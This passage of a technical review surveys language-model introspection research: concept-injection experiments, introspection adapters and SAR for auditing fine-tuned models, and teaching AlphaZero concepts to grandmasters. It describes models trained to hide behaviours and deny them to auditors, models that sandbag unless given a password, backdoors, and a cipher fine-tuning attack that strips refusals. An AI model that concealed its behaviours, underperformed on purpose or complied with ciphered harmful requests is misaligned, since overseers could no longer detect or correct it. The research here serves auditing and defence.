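In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the same comparison to a model's internal workings. They used existing interpretability methods to establish facts about a target model, then fine-tuned "explainer" models to state those facts. In one task, the explainer received a direction from the target's activations and had to describe the texts that activated it.

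In a second task, the researchers took an activation from "Rome is the capital of" and put it into the target's processing of "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what. In a third task, the explainer had to predict the same thing when a hint was removed from a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were exactly right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

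| Explainer | Swapping an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B was also better than Qwen3-8B at describing Llama's features, scoring 76 out of 100 to Qwen's 70. It reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores with less than 1 percent of the training data.

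The scores of other explainers suggest that much of this advantage comes from similarity to the target. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, described the target's features as well as the target did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 when Li and colleagues first trained a mapping between the two models' activations. A copy of the target starts with an advantage because it can already read vectors in the target's format, and the verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder has the same advantage.

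The hint task involved only text, so format can't explain its result. The hint result is therefore the best evidence here for privileged access. But it conflicts with the results of Binder and colleagues on hints, and with those of *Would this change your answer?*, which used almost the same pair of models on ordinary prompts.

Another check is whether a report has the same internal causes as the behaviour it describes. Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of a model contributed to its choices, and how much each part contributed to its reports of what it had weighed in choosing. The two patterns were significantly more alike in models whose reports were accurate. An auditor could make this comparison without knowing the correct report, but so far the evidence comes only from models trained on these artificial preferences.

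### Injecting a thought

Lindsey's experiment avoids the need for an outsider by giving the model a state that the researcher already knows. The method, concept injection, combines steering with a question about the steering. To obtain a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation at one layer just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activation for the same request with other words:

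v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The difference roughly represents what is particular to bread. In a new conversation, researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model reads the question and writes its reply, a program adds α · v to its activations, where α sets the strength. The text does not mention bread. On control trials, the program adds nothing.

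A judge model counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, and only then named the right concept. The claim had to come first because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own words. Detection is also stronger evidence than naming. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model might write it without recognising anything, as in the "love" example, but the vector has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection.

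Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials under the best conditions, with the concept injected about two thirds of the way through the model at a strength of 2 or 4. It did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Opus 4 did about as well. Other Claude models did worse, and their success was not strongly related to their general ability. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. Some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often gave false alarms, as did base models. No base model named injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms.

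Most trials failed. Models usually missed weak injections, and strong injections dominated the reply, as when "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Opus denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful replies contained unsupported details, such as a claim that the thought arrived like a whisper. Lindsey treats only the detection and the concept's name as verified.

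In a related experiment, Lindsey prefilled Opus 4.1's reply with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model tended to say it had meant the word and explain why. It therefore seems to use its earlier activations, not only the text, to judge whether a reply was its own.

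### A bias towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers from Opus 4.1. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed the same check. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked it whether it had detected an injected thought, and its adjusted accuracy reached 97.3 percent. But the injections also made it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

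At the setting with the highest accuracy, the injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on the absurd questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999 and were almost equal in size. The bias toward "yes" therefore explained all of the apparent detection.

A better test makes the model choose between places in the text, because a general tendency to say "yes" won't help it. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which it was. Llama chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, Llama picked the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time. Llama could do both tasks only when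 the injection was in the early layers.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, ran these tests on six small models. With five sentences and the best settings, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance, while those with 3 and 8 billion were right about 65 and 88 percent of the time, respectively. Accuracy depended heavily on the settings. With ten sentences, the largest Llama's accuracy averaged only 16.8 percent across many layers and strengths.

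Fine-tuning on the ten-sentence task raised the smallest model's average accuracy on that task from 9.6 to 60.6 percent. On the strength task, which it had not trained on, its average rose from 30 to at most 52 percent, barely better than guessing, although its accuracy at the best settings rose from 50 to 100 percent.

A model could also pass the sentence test by choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question, because the disturbance attracts its attention. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disturbed one of two sentences without using any concept, either by setting random activation values to zero or by adding random noise. Once the disturbance was strong enough, eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80 percent of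 the time, and most reached 100 percent. Over a wide range of strengths, the models also correctly answered at least 95 percent of simple questions about the sentences' content, such as which one was about animals, so they were not just choosing the disturbed sentence every time.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Detecting an injection and identifying its content seem to be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. The models gave no false alarms in a total of 80 control trials. Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 54 percent of coherent replies at its best layer for detection, but it named the right concept in at most 14 percent at any layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32 and 13 percent.

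The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. On this account, the correct guesses occur because steering makes the model more likely to talk about the injected concept.

Their control questions also show that a high detection rate can easily mislead. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as if it had hands 29 percent of the time, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. There, it said "yes" more often to the real question than to any control question, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than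 the raw detection rate suggests.

### How detection works inside the model

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Features that they call gates normally push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each responding to a particular kind of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal level during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The model relied mostly on different, later layers to name the concept.

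Training a model to be a chatbot can both create this ability and hide it. OLMo 3.1 32B detected planted thoughts reliably only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before that, it claimed to detect a thought at least as often when none had been planted as when one had. But chatbots also learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

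*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which the injection affected only an earlier part of the conversation and had stopped by the time the model replied. Giving the model an accurate explanation of how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used one task to test whether models could detect an injected concept and locate it. They marked ten words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to answer with a position or "none". Gemma 3 12B gave the right position in 66 percent of trials with an injection and answered "none" in 88 percent of trials without one. Qwen3-4B scored 54 and 89 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 44 and 63 percent. The researchers used only concepts that had worked well in a preliminary round,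 which favoured the models.

Zou and colleagues found one group of attention heads that affected whether a model reported a change, and one or two others that affected which position it gave. They combined the first group's output from one injection with the second group's output from an injection at a different position. The model usually gave the position from the second group's injection. When the first group's output came from a run with no injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the other heads still supplied a position.

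Random vectors did not work in this task, which seems to contradict the finding that models can locate random noise. But Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a whole sentence at every layer, a much larger change than the one Zou and colleagues made to one word at one layer.

### From detecting a disturbance to reporting a state

In Lindsey's trials, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has injected a concept, so a correct answer does not show whether the model detected the injection or only an unusual state. To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. They also could not reliably tell the prompt's influence from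 an injection when given both as options.

Models that process images can make a similar mistake. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that models given a picture often reported an injected concept as something visible in it.

Singh and colleagues compare such detection to a program that prints a warning whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The warnings could be perfectly reliable even if the program didn't monitor its own states in any richer sense. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection, provided the report depends on the change and is not just a direct translation of it. Their disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. For extracting latent knowledge, it matters more whether a model that can detect a disturbance can also report its ordinary states. Success at the sentence test is weak evidence that it can.

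*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found that the information needed for that test is very easy to obtain. Early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B, a linear probe on the model's final position identified which of nine sentences had been altered 98.3 percent of the time, while the model still answered at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time. Even before training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time. The network's structure carries traces of the disturbance forward, so the model may only have to learn to use an existing signal. The paper does not show that the model uses the same signal as the probe.

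A state with more influence on behaviour can still go unreported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain into language models. The state changed the models' behaviour, and a probe could still detect it at the point where they formed their answers. Yet when asked about the state, even while it was present, the models reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than they did under matched control injections. After training, however, a model could name the state without error.

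## Introspection adapters: training models to report what they learned

Training might also get a model to report behaviour that it has learned but does not mention. This requires correct reports to train on, which are lacking because nobody has a full list of what a chatbot has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) get around this by fine-tuning many copies of one model, each to have a different known behaviour. They then train a single LoRA adapter that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. They hope the adapter will also work on a copy whose behaviour nobody knows.

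### A narrow forerunner

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, had tried this with much simpler behaviours. They made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a small model. Each copy kept referring to one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. With Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. A second adapter could state the headline behind copies that had each learned to write news stories about one event.

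Neither adapter worked on the other's task: the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 codes right on any of five models. They suggest that a model can name a behaviour by activating some version of it, but to name the trigger it would have to work backwards through whatever detects the trigger. Similarly, a program that checks passwords may not reveal the correct one.

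Shenoy and colleagues used a larger model (mostly Llama 3.3 70B), a much wider range of behaviours and an extra stage of training. They consider the larger model the most important of these changes.

### How the adapter learns

The training set contains 682 fine-tuned copies in eight categories, although most of the adapters trained on only some of them.

| Category | Copies | Example of a behaviour |
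|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors, but only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless quirks |
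| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |

Let M be the original model, Δᵢ the added weights that give copy i its behaviour, and A the introspection adapter. The training program adds both sets of weights to M and asks a general question x, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. It then adjusts A to make a correct first-person description y more probable, by minimising

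L(A) = −average of log p(y | x), where p comes from M + Δᵢ + A

over all the copies and questions. If the model gives a word of the right description a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11. M and Δᵢ stay fixed throughout. Many copies get the same questions, so A can't do well by learning one answer to each. The answer has to depend on Δᵢ.

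An adapter trained this way still invents behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues therefore hold back a tenth of the behaviours for a second stage, which uses a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation. The adapter describes the model copies with these behaviours, and a judge model rates each description from 1 to 10. In each training pair, the better answer must score at least 7, and the worse one at least 2 points lower. The researchers also add true descriptions as perfect answers and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as bad ones. They instruct the judge to give low scores to claims that would fit any assistant, such as "I try to be helpful", so this stage discourages empty answers as well as invented ones. The second stage improved reports on new copies of the kinds used in training and on models built by other researchers.

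The training data could also make the quirks too easy to identify. If a copy that always picks the cheapest home also gives price as its reason each time, the adapter could learn to repeat that reason. Shenoy and colleagues rewrote the answers to remove such explanations while keeping the choices. They also gave the backdoored copies examples in which the wrong trigger gets an ordinary answer, and included rare quirks in only 6 to 15 percent of a copy's training examples. These controls remove the easiest cues, but the copies were still briefly fine-tuned on artificial data, which can leave unusually clear traces, as the Taboo models showed.

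### Models that refuse to confess

The main test uses models that other researchers had trained not to admit to their behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing programs that pass tests by hard-coding the answers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from invented documents that described it. An automated system then tried to get the models to confess, and the researchers trained them on versions of those conversations with the confessions removed. For half of the models, this training also penalised the original confessions.

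An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model by chatting with it and using one extra tool. The agent then makes ten predictions about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report success rates of 59 percent with the introspection adapter, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best white-box tool, an activation oracle.

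The adapter's lead may be smaller than this. Sheshadri and colleagues report a 58 percent success rate for a tool in which a second model writes many texts for the audited model to continue outside the chat format. The tool worked mainly on models trained on documents, where it reached more than 80 percent, and helped little with those trained on conversations. They also found that the agent can ignore or misread good evidence from a tool, so the success rates partly measure how easy a tool is to use. This gives an adapter that answers in plain sentences an advantage over a tool that returns a list of tokens.

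When Shenoy and colleagues asked the 56 models direct questions with the adapter attached, 50 gave at least one correct description. This standard is lenient, since a model could pass with one correct answer among many wrong ones.

Some of the adapter's failures may occur because the model never learned the behaviour it was supposed to report. *AuditBench* also comes in a smaller version based on Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of those models and found that only 7 clearly showed their stated behaviour, meaning that it appeared in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and much more often than in the original model's. If a model reports a behaviour it never learned, the benchmark counts an inaccurate self-description as a success.

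### Symptoms without the cause

Shenoy and colleagues also tested a Llama version of the model with a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. Across 100 questions, it reported 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without. One of the 16 was a bias that its training had not directly instilled. But it never reported the objective itself. In the original version, by contrast, natural language autoencoders had helped to find the objective but not more of the biases. The adapter had been trained on copies with mostly separate behaviours, and its training never required it to identify a common cause.

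A similar gap appeared in nine models that refuse harmful requests in plain text but comply when the request is in a cipher. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could easily miss this attack, because the training data look either harmless or unreadable. Shenoy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense each model's self-reports into five predictions. At least one prediction was right in 57.8 percent of attempts, and seven of the nine models were caught at least once. The reports described the loss of refusals but never mentioned a cipher.

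The weakest of these results concerns two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, they reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of their answers, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. But none of the conditions they reported for sandbagging matched the ones they actually used. They usually described a password, as in the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter may have detected some other feature that these models share with its sandbagging examples, and they had no harmless Llama models as a control.

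### What improves the reports

The adapter works much better on larger models. On new copies with the same kinds of behaviour as in training, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7 percent for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10 percent at every size.

More varied training helped less with unfamiliar models than with familiar kinds of behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of training categories from one to seven on Qwen3-14B, the share of correct reports on familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 20.5 to 64.4 percent. On the unfamiliar models in AuditBench, it rose from 1.9 to 10.0 percent with five categories and then levelled off.

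One reason may be memorisation. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (*WaXup*, 2026) found that an adapter trained on 520 Qwen3-14B copies had almost memorised them within about 300 steps, after which its AuditBench results stopped improving. To create more examples with little compute, they averaged the weights of two copies and trained the adapter to describe both behaviours. This raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31 percent. The gain was only 0.36 points on the hardest group of models, which had learned from documents and been penalised for confessing. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that these models are too different from the training copies for any mixture of those copies to help.

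An adapter is also much worse at reporting behaviour the model already had before the adapter's training began. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues started with two AuditBench models, fine-tuned copies of each to have other behaviours, and trained adapters to report only those. On the starting models, the adapters reported the original hidden behaviours in 8 and 10 percent of answers. When the researchers instead added the same behaviours after the adapter's training, the rates were 22 and 26 percent. Without an adapter, the rates were zero.

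Surprisingly, the adapters reported these behaviours even though training discouraged this. Every training copy had the behaviours, but they were never the right answer. Such behaviours are more relevant to finding out what a released chatbot has learned, because most of its habits come from its main training and not from a small later addition.

### An adapter made for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model they audit, using that model and its fine-tuning data but no collection of other models with known behaviours. Their method, SAR, is meant to keep the learned behaviour active inside the model while it answers questions about itself, so that it does not just repeat stock claims about being helpful.

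They first run the model on up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and on the same number of ordinary prompts. At each of eight layers, they record the activation just before the reply begins. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction v that should represent the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter on 37 general questions with a loss in three parts:

L = L(text) + L(behaviour) + 10 · L(style)

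The text loss is the usual token-prediction loss, and keeps the answers fluent. The behaviour loss at each layer is max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)), where h is the activation during the answer and cos is the cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15, and the penalty is zero once the similarity reaches 0.2. The style loss keeps the model describing the behaviour instead of performing it. Without it, a model that switches to French might answer in French instead of reporting the switch. Kutsyk and Zieliński obtained the direction for this loss from 168 pairs of answers, in which one answer mentions a feature such as a language or format and the other is written in it. The method stopped working when they removed any of the three losses.

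They compared SAR with the published introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was right. SAR's average hit rate was 66 percent and the introspection adapter's was 39 percent. The introspection adapter got every question right for a model that slips French phrases into its replies, but none for a model that switches to French completely. For the second model, and for another that turns its replies into requests for cooperation, at least 99 percent of the adapter's answers confidently described a behaviour the model did not have. SAR gave some correct reports for both models.

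The introspection adapter's performance also depended on small technical details of how a behavior was implanted. When Kutsyk and Zieliński implanted the French phrases with different LoRA settings, the adapter's hit rate fell from 100 to 10 percent, while SAR's stayed between 61 and 81 percent. This matters because an auditor might not know which settings a developer used.

A judge model found invented behaviours in 29 percent of all SAR's answers, half the introspection adapter's 59 percent. Labels from six independent raters suggest a smaller improvement, with the introspection adapter inventing behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as SAR.

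SAR uses the fine-tuning data, so its reports might only summarise what an auditor could read there directly. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by applying SAR to the French-switching model at five points in its training, using the same data each time. The hit rate was at most 8 percent before the model had properly learned to switch languages and above 50 percent afterwards, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

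SAR could also report behavior that went beyond the examples. One model was trained only on false answers to trivia questions but came to give false answers much more widely. The judge classed 420 of SAR's 500 answers as descriptions of this general tendency, and none of the introspection adapter's. The figure of 420 is probably much too high, because the raters accepted only about 30 percent of the judge's verdicts of this kind.

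Neither method can identify when a behaviour occurs. Both often identify the right behaviour but give a made-up condition for it, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. An auditor would learn that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice but not which requests to block. SAR also needs the fine-tuning data, which outside auditors may not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested SAR only on models that had learned from example answers, not on behaviour learned through rewards.

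### Reading the model or guessing the answer

An introspection adapter could get a low training loss either by reading what a copy of the model has learned or by learning which behaviours researchers tend to implant and naming a likely one. The same ambiguity is behind the impossibility theorems. But the training labels here are unusually good, because the researchers chose each behaviour and don't have to judge whether a report sounds right.

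However, those labels describe what the researchers meant to teach, which is not always what the copy learned. Some copies, especially those with rare quirks, never showed the intended behaviour in tests. Shenoy and colleagues kept them in the training set with the intended behaviour as the correct answer, and found that leaving out the rare-quirk copies made little difference. The adapter is therefore partly learning to report what the researchers intended, though in most copies this is also what the copy learned.

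The best evidence against pure guessing comes from the simplest experiments. A guesser could not have named nearly all of Goel's 100 unseen topics, because they varied so widely. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) tested this more directly by giving a trained model either the right set of added weights or a set that encoded something else of the same type. The right weights made the correct description about 13 percent more probable per token. The effect is small, but guessing from general knowledge would produce none. SAR's results at different points in training are further evidence that a trained report can depend on the model's state, though SAR is a different method.

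The AuditBench success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent has ten guesses and can check each idea by chatting with the model. Even a list of typical hidden behaviours might help it. The test on the 16 biases has a similar problem. Shenoy and colleagues compared the model with and without the adapter, but the model without it reported almost none of them, so an adapter that only guessed would also name more. A better control would attach the adapter to a model without those biases and count how many it named. The sandbagging test included such a comparison, and the rate of false claims was almost half the rate of apparently true ones.

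Other results show that the adapter does sometimes guess. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models with no implanted behaviour, it often reported behaviours from its training set. In one audit of a cipher model, its top prediction was that the model plays down medical emergencies, which the researchers recognised as something the adapter often made up. Adding the harmless medical experts and similar copies to the training set also lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. The audited models had not changed, so the adapter must have become less likely to report harmful behaviour in general.

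Part of the cause is that the adapter never trains on a copy with nothing to report. SAR's training questions have a similar bias because they come with the start of an answer, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is". Chen and colleagues tried to correct this by also training on empty and random sets of weights, for which the right response was that there was nothing to describe. But even with 100 attempts, their model produced a correct description for only 2 percent of newly learned facts and 16 percent of behaviours. Learning to abstain may not have caused these low scores, because the task was also harder than the earlier ones. The model had to state specific facts in answer to questions that gave no hint of the subject.

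### Whether a trained report is introspection

The adapter seems to bring out information that the model already holds in an accessible form. On Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter that changed a single layer achieved 69 percent of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues also applied the logit lens to a copy that adds safety warnings to every sentence. When the copy described itself without an adapter, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers but faded before the output. With a minimal adapter, they lasted to the final layer and the model could report the behaviour. This is only one example, but it suggests how a small adapter could produce accurate reports without relying on guesses.

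Shenoy and colleagues call the result "faithful introspection" in a conference abstract, but their full paper does not claim that the adapter gives a model privileged access to itself. A model could report accurately by recalling a stored fact about itself, as Singh and colleagues say of the reports on Macbeth's preferences, rather than by observing how it makes a decision. An auditor could use either kind of report, but a stored fact may go out of date when the model's behaviour changes.

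Some evidence suggests that trained reports can keep up with changes in a model's behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were trained to describe. This happened only while the two models remained similar enough, so it may not extend to an adapter that describes a very unfamiliar model.

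Atkinson and colleagues compared the internal causes of a model's choices with those of its reports. The average similarity was 0.34 for their accurate models and 0.08 for the others. This comparison might distinguish grounded reports from those that are correct by chance. For an introspection adapter, it could show whether a claim about flattery, for example, depends on the weights that make the model flatter people. The test would require examples of the flattery, which an auditor could try to produce once the adapter had suggested what to look for.

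## Teaching people a concept that a machine has learned

An introspection adapter learns from descriptions that people wrote, so it works best for behaviours that people have words for. Probes usually depend on labels that people chose, and a natural language autoencoder has to put every activation into English. But a model may have concepts that no human word fits. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) compares explaining such a concept to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, a bond somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and takes time to grow. Kim thinks a foreigner would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to really understand the word.

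Researchers have tried two ways to convey a machine's concept when people have no word for it. One group taught chess grandmasters a program's ideas by example, without describing the ideas. Another group added new words to a language model's vocabulary and asked the model what they meant.

### Finding ideas in a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero is not a language model and cannot explain its moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, although the network was not trained on human games.

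Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and represent it as a direction v in the activations of one layer. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. If an idea motivated the line of play that the search preferred, it should be more strongly present there than in the lines that the search rejected. They therefore looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

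v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.9) in the preferred line and (0.7, 0.2) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1) gives scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so it satisfies the condition using only the second number. Keeping v small removes whatever the comparison doesn't need. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so any working version has to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

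Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident. They also used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because they wanted ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

### Teaching another network first

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They collected positions that exemplified the concept, then chose as the student the latest saved version that picked the same best move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20 percent of them. They trained the student to match the final AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest.

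A student that has learned the concept should improve on new positions, and by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering out concepts that failed this test removed 97.6 percent of them. Students taught with a concept's positions also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each group of activations. A concept passed if, for every number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from the human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

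An idea is novel in this sense if it is missing from games people have played. A grandmaster might still understand it but rarely get to use it. AlphaZero's games also differed only slightly from human games overall, spanning about 5 and 3 percent more directions in the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched for concepts.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each studied a different set of three or four. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

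| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black to push a pawn, and planned to retreat it to the grandmaster's square afterwards. The pawn move weakens the black king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

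Every player improved, which is encouraging because, as Kim notes, coaches can spend weeks or even years teaching such players one new thing. But four players and about 50 puzzles at each stage are very little data. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and whole-number changes with that pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence for that is weaker than reported.

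Practice could also explain part of the improvement. In the thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) notes that the study did not test the players on a concept they had not been taught. They might have learned more generally to look for the kind of move a computer would play. Schut doubts that this effect was large, since players at this level already work extensively with chess programs. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then chose another.

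### What the players could not ask

Even the researchers had trouble saying what the players had learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what two of the concept's puzzles have in common. They could see which moves AlphaZero preferred, but they could not ask it to explain the concept.

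To get some idea of what AlphaZero's concepts mean, they drew a graph linking these to named concepts that occur in the same positions. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English translation, through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". For example, the bishop concept was linked to "space" and "recapture". But the full graph contained 29 percent of all possible links, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means.

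The players may also have learned something useful that differs from what AlphaZero represents. Schut accepts this and argues that it may not matter if the goal is to advance human understanding. It matters more for checking whether a model is honest, because that requires knowing what the model itself represents.

### Adding a word to a language model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small chatbot. They added a new token to its vocabulary and used it in requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", where "~" stands for the new word. They paired each request with an answer that showed the intended behaviour, such as replying in a single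 sentence.

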